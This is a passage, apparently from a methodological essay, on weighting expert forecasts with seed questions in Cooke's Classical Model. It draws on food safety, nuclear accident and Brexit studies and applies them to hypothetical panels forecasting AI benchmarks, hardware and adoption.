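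The improvement on software looks larger, but other things changed besides training. From the second set onwards, the participants also received more facts about each project and a table of comparable projects. The later sets also included new kinds of question, such as the year a project began. Answering 2000 when the truth is 2005 gives an error of only 0.25%, so questions about dates can lower the measured error even if nobody has learned anything.

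The seven people who took both courses provide a more direct test, because they took the trivia course the day before the software course. Compared with seven colleagues who took only the software course, they gave wider ranges, and their ranges contained the correct answer more often in every set, though this last difference was statistically significant only in the second set. Their best guesses were not reliably closer to the truth. Trivia training therefore seems to have changed how they stated uncertainty without teaching them anything about software. The result is tentative because the groups were so small, and one person who took both courses reported slipping back into bad habits on the first software set.

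A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked 54 students and recent graduates of petroleum engineering for 80% ranges on 30 general-knowledge questions. Twenty-five of them then received a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to widen their ranges, while the other 29 received nothing. Everyone then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering.

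On general knowledge, the trained group's ranges contained 42% of the answers before training and about 60% afterwards. On petroleum engineering, they contained about 50%, almost exactly the same as the untrained group's. By that comparison, none of the training carried over. But the trained group had started slightly behind the untrained group, and 50% was a significant improvement on its own 42%, which suggests that nearly half of the gain carried over. Babadimas and colleagues conclude that if skill did transfer, the transfer was "less than complete".

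The comparison with the untrained group deserves more trust, because a change of subject could alter anyone's score. However, the researchers moved two people into the untrained group after they failed a short quiz on the document, and 72% of that group had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The participants were students, and the questions had to be general enough for every year of the degree.

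Babadimas and colleagues suspect that the students did not recognise that the lesson applied to their own subject, and suggest telling people to apply it. They also cite a 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which training improved performance on similar tasks but not on dissimilar ones. An analyst with an AI panel could act on both points by training all the panelists on a mixture of benchmark, hardware and adoption questions, then reminding them of their earlier misses before each new subject.

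Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that they know of no formal study showing whether practice questions should come from the experts' field or from general topics such as sport and weather. They advise using both where possible.

### Performance weights within one field

None of these experiments combined anyone's answers. Ideally, analysts would test whether the Classical Model's weights help on new questions by waiting for the answers to the target questions, but those answers seldom arrive in time. Analysts instead use cross-validation, in which they hide some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and score the weighted combination on the hidden ones.

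TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *4.6.2 Out-of-sample validation* describes the typical split as 80% of the seeds for setting the weights and 20% for the test. With ten seeds, this leaves two for the test. The combination's accuracy is then 0.94 if the two answers fall in different middle bins, 0.36 if they fall in the same middle bin, and 0.19 if one falls outside the 90% range. A single split is therefore nearly useless, but the analyst can average over all 45 ways to choose two seeds out of ten.

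According to Hanea and colleagues, the largest analysis of this kind is Colson and Cooke's 2017 analysis of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 mentioned earlier. When Colson and Cooke scored each combination on the seeds that had set its weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. On hidden seeds, performance weights won in 26, judged by the product of accuracy and information. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, the chance of 26 or more wins would be less than one in a thousand.

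But equal weights were more accurate on the hidden seeds. Performance weights scored higher on the product of accuracy and information because their ranges were narrower. Suppose equal weights have an accuracy of 0.60 and an information score of 0.30, while performance weights have 0.45 and 0.60. The products are 0.18 and 0.27, so performance weights score higher despite being less accurate. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. Someone planning for a disaster may care more about whether the ranges can be trusted than about how narrow they are.

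Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, questioned the case for performance weights in 2008. He hid one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this method is biased against performance weights, because hiding a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight on that question.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose two experts have equal information scores and their ten seeds fall 1, 4, 4, 1 and 2, 3, 3, 2 respectively. The second expert gets 11% of the weight. If the analyst hides a question that the second expert missed and the first caught, the second expert's accuracy score on the other nine rises from 0.10 to 0.27 and the first expert's falls from 0.83 to 0.73. The second expert therefore gets 27% of the weight on the hidden question, which she got wrong.

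Hiding two seeds out of ten does not entirely remove this effect, so the 26 wins may slightly understate the advantage of performance weights on similar questions. However, the hidden seeds resemble the other seeds more than targets usually do, because the same analyst wrote them all on the same subjects and their answers were available at about the same time. Cross-validation can show that skill carries over from one seed to another, but a target about the distant future differs from the seeds much more than they differ from each other.

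There is also an objection to fine differences in weight between experts. In *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, Hanea and Hemming give an example in which moving one of ten answers to the next bin cuts an expert's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.31. They ask why an analyst should also optimise the weights if seeds already identify badly calibrated experts. One possible compromise is to exclude experts who do very badly and weight the rest equally.

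Hanea and colleagues point out that equal weights often do well against more complicated methods. But they defend seed questions whether or not performance weights do better, because without known answers an analyst can't tell which combination is better, or whether any of them is good.

### Seeds from unrelated fields

Hanea and colleagues say that seeds should cover every sub-domain of a study. They refer readers to a 2021 study led by Victoria Hemming on extrapolation between sub-domains. It is the most direct test of what happens when the seeds do not match the targets.

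Good seeds on the subject of the targets can be hard to find, so an analyst may have to either give up on performance weights or use seeds on other subjects, which are easier to get. Hemming and her co-authors therefore used seed sets that included many "irrelevant" questions, meaning ones that an analyst would ordinarily consider outside the domain of the targets. They set Classical Model weights with these seeds and tested the weighted combinations against equal weights on questions they had not used to set the weights.

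Performance weights again beat equal weights on the product of accuracy and information, but not on accuracy alone. Weights from relevant and irrelevant questions performed about equally well. Yet the experts could not adapt their knowledge across very different fields. A combination's performance on the seeds that set its weights also poorly predicted its performance on new irrelevant questions. Hemming and her co-authors advise analysts who can't find relevant seeds to use equal weights and improve the experts' judgements in other ways.

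This advice may seem odd. If irrelevant seeds produce weights as good as those from relevant seeds, why not use them?

An expert's weight depends only on how that expert compares with the others. Suppose two experts with equal information scores have accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1 on relevant seeds, and 0.005 and 0.001 on irrelevant ones. In both cases the first expert gets 83% of the weight, unless the analyst has set a minimum accuracy. The weights alone do not show that both experts did badly on the irrelevant seeds, where their accuracies are far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

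Performance weights can also raise the information score without finding the better experts. When experts disagree, an equally weighted combination is wide because it has to cover all their answers. Giving most of the weight to one or two people makes it narrower, almost regardless of who they are. If this is why performance weights scored higher on the product of accuracy and information but not on accuracy alone, relevant and irrelevant seeds could do equally well because neither identified much skill.

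Anyone with the original answers could test this by randomly shuffling the weights among the experts and rescoring the combinations. If the shuffled weights also beat equal weights on the product, the gain comes from concentrating the weight on fewer experts. If they don't, the seeds measured something about the experts, which for the irrelevant seeds was probably a general skill at stating uncertainty.

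The advice to use equal weights makes sense under either explanation. An analyst with only irrelevant seeds would be relying on a check that Hemming and her co-authors found unreliable, and any improvement they hoped for would not be in accuracy. Equal weights are easier to defend to a sceptical reviewer, and the time spent writing irrelevant seeds could go into better briefings or training.

Discussion is another possibility. Hanea and colleagues report that a group's judgement usually improves when experts estimate privately, discuss their reasons and then estimate privately again. Discussion can also make a forecast worse, as in the 2022 tournament, where the experts seem to have moved away from a better forecast of training costs.

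### Seeds on neighbouring AI subjects

Benchmarks, hardware and adoption are much closer to one another than the fields in Hemming's study. If irrelevant seeds did no harm there, an analyst can safely use benchmark seeds to weight forecasts of adoption, provided that the study's relevant and irrelevant seeds measured the same real skill. If both measured mostly noise, the study gives no reason to trust either kind of AI seed.

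Some errors may even be worse when a question is close to the expert's field. A chip analyst estimating the number of seabirds on an island knows that she is guessing and may give a very wide range, but when asked what share of firms use AI, she may feel that she knows the subject because she reads about it every day. In the earlier example, her accuracy fell so far because she kept her usual ranges. The software engineers' narrow ranges on questions close to their work suggest that this overconfidence does occur, though that study did not directly compare near and distant fields.

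The same events also affect different AI subjects. In a year of rapid progress, someone who expects rapid progress everywhere may do well on questions about benchmarks, data centres and adoption. Her scores will be correlated across the three subjects, as they would be if she had a general forecasting skill. As with the tournament's specialists, seed questions about developments that might disappoint would help to distinguish optimism from skill.

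If skill at stating uncertainty does carry over, an analyst can use all the AI seeds together to look for overconfidence. The expert whose 90% ranges contain only 59% of answers has about a 15% chance of missing no more than two of ten independent seeds and so looking respectable. On thirty, her chance of missing no more than six is about 1%. Correlated outcomes would weaken the advantage of using more seeds, but thirty mixed seeds could still reveal a general habit of giving narrow ranges better than ten from one subject.

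The pooled count would still miss someone whose ranges are too narrow only outside her own field, so the analyst should also check each subject separately. Differences in knowledge are a stronger reason to use separate sets of questions, because an expert's errors on hardware may be a poor guide to her errors on adoption, even if she is equally honest about both. Item weights would help only if she gives wider ranges where she knows less, and the analyst most needs to find people who don't realise they know less.

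The format of the questions matters too. Hanea and colleagues want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, because they see no reason to assume that someone who is good at one kind of task will be good at another. Most of the AI seeds discussed so far ask for a range for a number that will be published within a year or two. Many of the targets ask for a single probability, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Hanea and Hemming note that checking someone's calibration on probabilities of this kind takes hundreds of similar questions, and there aren't that many about catastrophes. An expert could do equally well on seeds about benchmarks, hardware and adoption without showing that she can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

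## Panels divided by specialty in food safety and nuclear risk

An analyst who doubts that skill carries over between subjects can divide a study among specialist panels and give each its own seeds. Two very large studies did this, one on foodborne disease for the World Health Organization (WHO) and one on nuclear accidents for the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A much smaller study, of British food prices after Brexit, kept one mixed panel but took its seeds from the history of the quantity it forecast.

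### Foodborne disease

The WHO wanted to know how much disease comes from food. Many of the microbes and parasites also reach people through water, soil, animals or other people, and few countries have data on what share of cases comes from each route. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes how 72 experts estimated these shares for 18 infections and for lead poisoning in 14 regions. A typical target question was what percentage of *Salmonella* cases in a region come from food.

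Experts proposed the hazards they felt suited to assess, and the organisers made the final choice after reviewing the experts' careers. For nine infections, including cholera and typhoid, experts answered only for regions they knew. For the other ten hazards, the organisers asked each expert about all 14 regions, so some may have had to answer about regions they didn't know well. The panel on *Echinococcus granulosus*, a tapeworm of dogs, attributed 51% to 53% of cases in every region to contact with animals. The tapeworm may spread the same way everywhere, or experts who knew only a few regions may have repeated one answer for the rest.

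The organisers wrote eight overlapping sets of seed questions for the infections and a separate set for lead, with ten to twelve questions in each. Writing ten seeds for each of the 266 combinations of hazard and region would have taken 2,660 questions. The sets for infections drew on food supply, child mortality, sanitation, disease surveillance and published reviews. The seeds included what share of its vegetables the most import-dependent region had imported in 2010, and what rate of confirmed *Campylobacter* infections the EU would report for 2012.

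These sets matched the hazards rather than the experts' professions. How a disease spreads depends on diet, hygiene and biology, so each panel included people from several disciplines, who all answered the same mixture of seeds. A microbiologist and a nutritionist could have earned similar weights on quite different questions. An analyst using benchmark and adoption seeds on a mixed AI panel would have the same problem on a larger scale.

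The experts did badly individually, and *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only four of the 72 had an accuracy score above 0.05, compared with more than a quarter of the experts in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Aspinall and colleagues blame the interview conditions, since newly trained interviewers questioned the experts remotely and in five languages. Seeds somewhat outside the experts' specialties could also have lowered the scores, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

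There were 112 panels, counting panels separately whenever their members or seeds differed. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of accuracy and information in 62% of them according to Hald and colleagues, and in 69% according to Aspinall and colleagues. Sixty-nine out of 112 is 62%, so the second figure may be a count printed as a percentage. Both figures are far below the 32 wins in 33 studies that Colson and Cooke found with the same kind of test, which scores the weights on the same seeds used to set them.

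Performance weights roughly doubled the average information score, from about 0.5 to 1.14. With information doubled, the weights lower the product of accuracy and information only if they cut accuracy by more than half, which probably happened in about a third of the panels. The accuracy of the weighted combinations was still acceptable in almost every panel. It fell below 0.05 only in the lead panel, where it was 0.045, and chance alone would produce about six such results among 112 well-calibrated panels.

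The panels shared experts and seed questions, and many differed by only a few members, so the 112 comparisons are far from independent. Aspinall and colleagues also considered cross-validation impracticable. But the overlap let them rank all 72 experts together by information score, which normally has meaning only within one panel, because so many had answered similar questions. The experts with the narrowest ranges tended to be the least accurate (a rank correlation of −0.40), though this pattern weakened among the more accurate experts.

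The experts may also have answered the seeds and the targets under different conditions. Hald and colleagues report that the experts answered the seeds by telephone without looking anything up, then had four weeks to complete the targets using any sources they liked. An expert who remembers statistics poorly but researches carefully would then get too little weight. Aspinall and colleagues, describing the same study, say the experts completed the targets in a single online session intended to capture immediate judgements.

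The hepatitis A estimates show how much could depend on the choice of seeds. Half the experts put food's share of hepatitis A near the 6% to 12% found in four national studies, and the other half put it much higher. For the European countries with the lowest mortality, the weighted combination was 42%, with a range of 2% to 75%. Seeds about how hepatitis A spreads might have favoured one side because its experts knew more about the subject, but seeds about vegetable imports could favour the right side only through luck or a general skill at stating uncertainty.

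### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear study began in 1991 and concerned two computer programs that estimate the consequences of an accident. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes eight joint panels, each responsible for one part of the calculation. One panel estimated how a radioactive cloud spreads and another how the material settles on the ground. Others estimated how it moves through soil, plants and animals into food, what doses people receive, or what illnesses appear within weeks or after decades.

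The panels had six to ten members each and answered 1,920 questions in total, from 77 on the spread of the cloud to 505 on deposited material and the doses it causes. The project paid its experts, who attended a training meeting, typically two days long, prepared their answers over six to ten weeks, and then went through them individually with two interviewers. Seeds were a small part of this work. The panel on internal doses (from material people inhale or swallow) had the most, 55, which made up at most a sixth of its questions. But the analysts needed help from research institutes in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands to write them.

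Cooke and Goossens list the results for each subject, with deposition split into dry and wet:

| Subject | Experts scored | Seeds | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of the cloud | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
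| Internal doses | 6 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 7 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Late health effects | 8 | 0 | none | none |

The analysts wrote seeds for late health effects, mainly cancers. The answers depended on the next results, due in 2001, from the long-running study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, so nobody could score the panel in time. The panel with 505 questions has no row in the results table.

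The problem with the soil and plants panel was its answers. All four experts scored 0.0001, and neither way of combining their answers scored higher. Thirty-one seeds are a severe test, but even when Cooke and Goossens scored the panel as if it had answered only ten, the two combinations reached just 0.04 and 0.01. They conclude that the seeds do not support the desired confidence in this panel's results.

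The seven early-health experts also did very poorly as individuals, each scoring 0.0001, but their weighted combination scored 0.23. Each person's ranges were too narrow, but together they covered the truth about as often as they should. An analyst who saw only the individual scores could not have told this panel from the one on soil and plants. An analyst who scored one combination across all the subjects might have missed the failure on soil, because good results elsewhere would have hidden it. Separate seed sets therefore help find the weak part of a study, even if the analyst never uses them to weight the experts.

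Because the panels were small, weighting experts by their scores could make the result depend heavily on one person. On dry deposition, one expert received all the weight, and removing that person lowers the combination's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.05. One expert also received all the weight on animals, but accuracy falls only from 0.75 to 0.64 without that person because a colleague was nearly as good.

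Dry and wet deposition belonged to the same panel but were scored separately, which gives a rare chance to check whether skill carries over between neighbouring subjects. Expert 2 had the highest accuracy score on both, with 0.52 on dry deposition and 0.01 on wet. If Expert 2 is the same person in both lists, choosing by the dry deposition seeds would have identified the best available expert on wet deposition but greatly overstated that expert's reliability. Wet deposition had more seeds, which makes the test harder, but this would lower a score of 0.52 only to about 0.38. This is a single case, and with seven or eight experts the same expert number would come first on both subjects by chance about one time in eight.

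The effect of the number of seeds also makes panels hard to compare. An expert whose ten seeds fall 2, 3, 3, 2 across the bins scores 0.10. If she answers fifty and they fall in the same proportions, 10, 15, 15, 10, she scores less than one in a million. Cooke and Goossens therefore warn against comparing panels until the analyst has scored them all as if they had the same number of seeds. The same problem arises within a panel when experts answer different numbers of seeds. Experts on internal doses answered between 28 and 55, and the scoring treated everyone as if they had answered 28. An AI panel that let economists skip the hardware questions would lose evidence in the same way.

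These scores did not affect the study's published distributions. Goossens and colleagues report that the project used equal weights for "programmatic reasons", which made the combined ranges relatively wide. Equal weighting did treat every panel alike, including the one without scores. But on dry and wet deposition, the equally weighted combinations had failed the study's own test, with an accuracy of 0.001.

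### Food prices after Brexit

The researchers in both studies had to judge whether their seeds were close enough to their targets. This was unusually simple in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (Barons and Aspinall, 2020), because the targets were changes in the price of ten kinds of food by June 2020 and the seeds were past changes in food prices. Experts on procurement, retail, farming, economics, statistics and household food security all answered the same questions. Barons and Aspinall didn't have to decide whether farming experts should have farming seeds, because the seeds tested what every expert was going to forecast.

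This saved the analysts from writing several seed sets, but it did not make experts easier to find. Barons and Aspinall sent 191 invitations to a three-day workshop in three rounds. Six outside experts could come, but two later withdrew, so six academics filled the rest of the ten-person panel.

The experts forecast a median rise of 6.1% if Britain left the European Union with a deal and 22.5% if it left without one. Their combined 95% quantile for vegetables without a deal was a rise of 63%. The largest two-year rise in vegetable prices since 1987 had been 27.1%. Seeds from that period can be used to test whether an expert understands ordinary price swings, but none can have an answer near 63%. An expert could do well on all of them by knowing how prices behave under stable trading rules, but leaving without a deal would have changed those rules.

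The outcome will never settle the matter, because the forecasts assumed that Britain would leave on 29 March 2019, and it did not.

Food prices also move together. Barons and Aspinall assumed a correlation of 0.75 between fruit and vegetable prices, since both depend on the weather. Ten seeds about ten foods in the same year would therefore count as fewer than ten independent seeds, as with correlated benchmark results. But an analyst with three decades of records can spread the seeds over many years. There is much less choice for AI, because the Census Bureau's broader question about firms' use of AI dates only from November 2025, and many benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

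### What carries over to an AI panel

Finding enough specialists should be possible, because LEAP alone has dozens of economists and AI company employees, and no nuclear panel had more than ten members. Getting enough of their time is harder. The WHO did not pay its experts, and 28 of the 100 who enrolled were missing from the final data, mostly because they were too busy. Very few of those invited finished the long survey of AI's economic effects. The nuclear experts gave several weeks of their time, but they were paid and each prepared for only one subject.

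Good seeds should be plentiful for benchmarks and scarcer for the slower effects of AI. Like the panel on late health effects, a panel on lasting changes in employment could end up with sensible seeds whose answers aren't known until after the study has closed.

The biggest difference is in how the specialists' answers are combined. Few people could forecast the number of cancers after a nuclear accident from start to finish. In the study, each panel estimated only its own part, and the computer programs joined the parts. An AI analyst could try the same with the share of firms that will have replaced a whole department with AI by 2035. Suppose evaluators give a 60% chance that AI will be able to do the work, hardware analysts give an 80% chance that, if it can, there will be enough computing to offer it widely, and economists expect 30% of firms to use it if both are true. Multiplying these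 gives an expected share of about 14%.

The economists' 30% depends on the AI they have in mind. They might say 10% for one that needs constant checking and 50% for one as reliable as a good employee. The final answer would then be anywhere from 5% to 24%, even if they agreed about the economics. The nuclear analysts handled this by fixing some conditions in the question and telling experts to allow for the rest. Cooke and Goossens give the example of an expert who is told that clouds cover five-eighths of the sky and asks whether they are high or low, because their height affects how much sunlight reaches the ground. The analyst replies that this is unknown and that her range should cover both. An economist would similarly need to know the AI's success rate on specified tasks and which of its other properties her range should cover.

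The nuclear analysts also asked only about quantities that someone could in principle measure. One program needed unobservable coefficients for the movement of radioactive material between layers of soil. The analysts asked how long half of the material would take to sink below a given depth, and worked back to the coefficients. Models of AI progress have similar unobservable inputs, such as the rate at which algorithms improve. A panel could instead estimate how much computing a developer will need next year to match a given benchmark score. Past values of the same quantity could serve as seeds, much as past prices did in the Brexit study.

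None of this tests the formula that combines the answers, so every panel could do well on its own seeds while the formula still gave a badly wrong share. The nuclear programs had been in development for years before the panels met, yet the organisers still did not require experts to believe in the models behind them. The three-part calculation for the department question is far cruder. It leaves out, for example, laws that might forbid the replacement and firms that start without the department.

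## One mixed AI panel scored in several ways

Suppose an AI panel consists of a benchmark evaluator, a hardware analyst and an economist. Each gives sensible ranges in their own field and much too narrow ones elsewhere. For every ten seeds in an expert's own field, the true values fall 0, 5, 5, 0 across the four bins. For every ten seeds outside it, they fall 3, 2, 2, 3. All three experts have the same information score, so only accuracy affects their weights.

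As in the first section's table, an expert who catches all ten answers scores 0.55, and an expert who misses six, when missing one would be normal, scores 0.002.

### The same answers with three different seed sets

The analyst running the study has a target question about chip prices. It asks what a fixed amount of AI computing will cost in 2030, as a percentage of today's price. The evaluator answers 20, 25 and 30, the hardware analyst 45, 50 and 55, and the economist 60, 65 and 70. The table gives each expert's accuracy with three possible seed sets, and the combined answer that results:

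| Seeds | Evaluator | Hardware analyst | Economist | Combined answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten of each kind | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 21, 50, 69 |
| Twenty benchmark, ten hardware, ten adoption | 0.006 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 20, 25, 30 |
| Ten hardware only | 0.002 | 0.55 | 0.002 | about 45, 50, 55 |

With ten seeds of each kind, every expert's counts are 6, 9, 9, 6. The statistic is 2 × 30 × (0.4 log 4 + 0.6 log 0.67), or 18.7, and the accuracy score is 0.0003. This is lower than the 0.002 that each expert gets on ten unfamiliar questions, even though they miss 40% of the answers here instead of 60%, because thirty seeds are stronger evidence than ten. The three scores are identical, so the experts get equal weights, which don't reflect who knows chips.

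Ten more benchmark seeds change this completely. The evaluator's counts become 6, 14, 14, 6, while the other two each have 9, 11, 11, 9. His accuracy is still far below 0.05, but it is about 15,000 times theirs. Because weights depend only on such ratios, he gets 99.99% of the weight on every target, including chip prices, where his record is very poor.

In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, a single expert received all the weight when each expert had one weight for the whole study. They explain that this happens more often because adding a second expert did not improve the combination than because only one expert did well. Hanea and Nane are more worried about panels where everybody scores 0.0001 or less and one member is merely the least bad. They think the evidence since 1991 favours equal weights in such cases.

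On the hardware seeds alone, the hardware analyst gets 99% of the weight. The same happens for the other two experts on seeds from their own fields.

The invented experts are unusually bad outside their fields. In a less extreme panel, each expert's seeds might fall 1, 4, 4, 1 in their own field and 2, 3, 3, 2 elsewhere. The benchmark-heavy set would still give the evaluator 89% of the weight on chip prices, whereas ten hardware seeds would give the hardware analyst 80%.

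### Fitting the seed mix to the targets

One remedy is to match the mix of seeds to the study's targets, and Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced selection when a study covers several sub-disciplines. However, a mix that is balanced across the whole study can still give the wrong weights for individual questions.

Suppose the study has forty targets, twenty about benchmarks, ten about hardware and ten about adoption. A matching seed set has the same mix that gave the evaluator all the weight. He is the right choice for half the targets but a terrible one for the rest. This might be a reasonable way to choose if the analyst had to pick one person to answer all forty questions, but the analyst doesn't have to.

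The weights are also very sensitive to small changes in the mix. Suppose the analyst starts with ten seeds of each kind, then swaps one hardware seed and one adoption seed for two more benchmark seeds, leaving 12 benchmark, 9 hardware and 9 adoption seeds. If the original three experts miss answers at their usual rates, the evaluator's share of the weight rises from a third to 91%. Few readers of a published study would notice the difference between the two seed sets.

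A fitted mix works better if each target draws on all three subjects in similar proportions, because an expert's average performance is then what matters. It also works if the experts are about equally good at everything. It fails when the targets fall into distinct groups and different experts know about each group, which is the usual reason for recruiting a mixed panel.

### What ten seeds can distinguish

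Separate seed sets solve the problem in the example because the experts' weaknesses are so large. An expert who misses 60% of answers will score below 0.05 on ten independent seeds about 90% of the time, but most real weaknesses are harder to detect.

Calleo simulated an overconfident expert whose ranges had the right centre but only 65% of the correct width, so her 90% ranges contained about 71% of the answers. With thirty independent seeds, she scored below 0.05 in 65% of trials. A direct calculation for ten seeds gives 27%. If she is overconfident on every subject, splitting thirty seeds into three sets makes her overconfidence much harder to detect from any one set.

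Colson and Cooke calculate that even an expert whose 90% ranges are well calibrated will miss three or more answers in ten about 7% of the time. Three experts and three seed sets give nine results. If the results were independent and all the ranges were well calibrated, there would be a 48% chance of at least one result with three or more misses.

Small differences between good scores are no more reliable. An expert whose seeds fall 1, 4, 4, 1 has missed two answers and scores 0.83, while the hardware analyst, who misses none in her own field, scores 0.55. If their information scores are equal, the first expert gets 60% of their combined weight. Those two misses would be a poor reason to give the first expert more weight than the analyst on questions about chips.

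More seeds would not fix this. With many independent seeds, an expert whose probabilities are exactly right is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 1, because the score is a p-value. So if two such experts have equal information, one will get at least twice the other's weight half the time, and at least ten times the other's weight one time in ten. Extra seeds do make bad experts easier to identify. An analyst can avoid the random differences in weight by using the scores only to exclude people who do very badly.

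The number of questions is also a practical obstacle. Hanea and Nane advise using at least 15 seeds in a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 targets. Three sets of 15 would total 45 seeds, more than the number of targets.

### How related seeds lose their value

Even ten seed questions may provide much less evidence than they appear to if one strong new model moves most of the results together.

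Calleo's correction starts with where each true value falls in an expert's stated distribution, which measures how surprised the expert should be. High and low surprises tend to cancel out when the seeds are independent, so the share of seeds in each bin stays fairly close to what the expert predicted. Correlated surprises make those shares vary more from one seed set to another, even when every probability the expert gave was right.

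Calleo measures this extra variation with a design effect, which is the average factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the bin shares. The effective number of seeds is the actual number divided by the design effect. If every pair among N seeds has the same correlation r, and experts state the usual three quantiles, the design effect is

1 + (N − 1) × (0.271r + 0.214r² + 0.150r³ + …)

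The coefficients come from the positions of the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. With r = 0.25, the second bracket is about 0.084. Ten seeds then have a design effect of 1.75, which makes them equivalent to 5.7 independent seeds. Thirty seeds are equivalent to 8.8 independent ones, and a hundred to 10.8.

The formula also explains why there is a ceiling. The design effect grows almost in proportion to N, so N divided by the design effect levels off. Keeping only the first term in the bracket gives an upper limit of 1 ÷ (0.271r), or 3.684 divided by the minimum correlation. If no pair of seeds has a correlation below 0.25, no number of seeds can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. At that point, an analyst should look for a different kind of question or wait for another year's results.

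If the ten hardware seeds have correlations of 0.25, the simplest correction scores them as 5.7 seeds. This raises the hardware analyst's accuracy on them from 0.55 to 0.75 and the other two experts' from 0.002 to 0.036. The analyst's share of the weight on chip prices falls from 99% to 91%.

Without a correction, adding related seeds can make the usual score reject more well-calibrated experts. In one set of Calleo's simulations with strong dependence, it rejected 14% of them with ten seeds, 39% with thirty and 68% with a hundred. Pooling related AI questions into one large set could therefore lead to more good experts being rejected than using three small sets would.

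### Estimating the correlation

In practice the analyst does not know the correlations, so Calleo estimates them from attributes of the seeds, such as the quantity measured, the region and the period. He assumes that seeds that share more attributes have more closely correlated surprises. In a study of oil and economic growth, his main estimates imply a correlation of about 0.36 between seeds that differ in one attribute, 0.13 for two and 0.05 for all three. With these correlations, the study's 20 seeds were worth about 11 independent ones.

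This was one of the three social-science studies mentioned earlier, whose 18 to 21 seeds were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. These figures depend on his assumptions. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 20 seeds on oil and growth could be worth 8 to 14, and the 21 seeds in a study of political violence 8 to 15. The main estimates also reached the limit he set on how far dependence could extend, so the data alone did not determine them.

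For AI seeds, natural attributes would be the subject, the quarter in which the answer appears and the organisation that publishes it. Two benchmark scores that the same laboratory reports in the same quarter would then count as closely related, and a benchmark score and a census figure from different years would count as nearly independent. Another analyst might prefer to record which model produced each result, and would get a different effective number.

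All the experts are scored against the same set of true values, which creates a harder problem. If ten benchmark results land above everybody's medians, the panel may habitually underestimate AI, or the year may have been unusual. Calleo points out that a single set of outcomes cannot fully separate these explanations. He designed his estimate of the correlation so that an expert's own bias does not inflate it, because otherwise biased experts would be partly excused. Earlier results for the same quantities would help, but many AI benchmarks have short histories.

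On a mixed panel, the usual score would also unfairly penalize well-calibrated people for being outside their field. Someone with inside knowledge of each benchmark makes largely unrelated errors. An economist who knows only the general pace of AI may give suitably wide ranges, but a year of fast progress will push all her results in the same direction. In one simulation with strong dependence between results, the usual score fell below 0.05 for 25.5% of well-calibrated generalists, compared with about 9% after correction.

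The correction does not fix a mismatched mix of seeds, because it adjusts how much evidence the seeds provide, while most of the evidence in the evaluator's favour concerns the wrong subject. In the forty-seed example, if correlations are 0.25 within each kind of seed and zero between kinds, the evaluator's share falls only from 99.99% to 97%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.25, it falls to 79%. On the ten hardware seeds alone, with the same correction, his share would be about 4%.

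With correlations of 0.25, ten benchmark seeds are equivalent to 5.7 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to 7.7. By doubling the number of benchmark seeds in the benchmark-heavy set, the analyst gained the equivalent of two independent seeds.

### Partial pooling

A compromise between one mixed set and three separate ones is to count an expert's results on other subjects for less. When setting weights for chip targets, the analyst could count each hardware seed fully and every other seed as a quarter of a seed. A fraction of zero gives separate sets, and a fraction of one gives a single pooled set. The rule is easy to understand, but fractional counts do not strictly fit the chi-squared comparison, and nobody seems to have tested the rule on a real panel.

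Suppose a hardware analyst has had bad luck. Her hardware seeds fall 2, 4, 3, 1, but her seeds on each of the other two subjects fall 1, 4, 4, 1. A colleague's hardware seeds happen to fall 1, 4, 4, 1, but his seeds on each of the other two subjects fall 3, 2, 2, 3. On the hardware seeds alone, she scores 0.31 and he scores 0.83, so she gets 27% of their combined weight. If each of the other seeds counts a quarter as much as a hardware seed, her counts become 2.5, 6, 5, 1.5 and his become 2.5, 5, 5, 2.5. Their scores are then 0.30 and 0.11, and her share rises to 73%.

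Partial pooling is right here if he is generally overconfident and was lucky on hardware, but wrong if he knows chips and is overconfident only on other topics. The original three specialists fit the second description, but a pooling fraction of a quarter does them no harm, because each still gets over 99% of the weight in their own field. Even with a fraction of a half, they keep 98%. They do so much better in their own fields than outside them that almost any method short of full pooling will identify the specialist.

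Choosing the fraction is difficult. People's overconfidence on one test is only weakly correlated with their overconfidence on unrelated tests, as discussed earlier, which suggests a small fraction. An analyst could try several fractions and see which best predicts performance on hidden seeds. But Calleo warns that random splits of related seeds will reward experts who were right about one shared event, and recommends keeping related seeds together. With AI seeds, this might mean hiding all the questions that depend on the same model release together. A study with thirty seeds may have only a handful of such groups, too few to estimate the fraction with any confidence.

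Partial pooling also fails when the same surprise affects several subjects. In a year of unexpectedly fast progress, an optimist's good results on adoption would count as evidence of skill on hardware.

### The cost of equal weights

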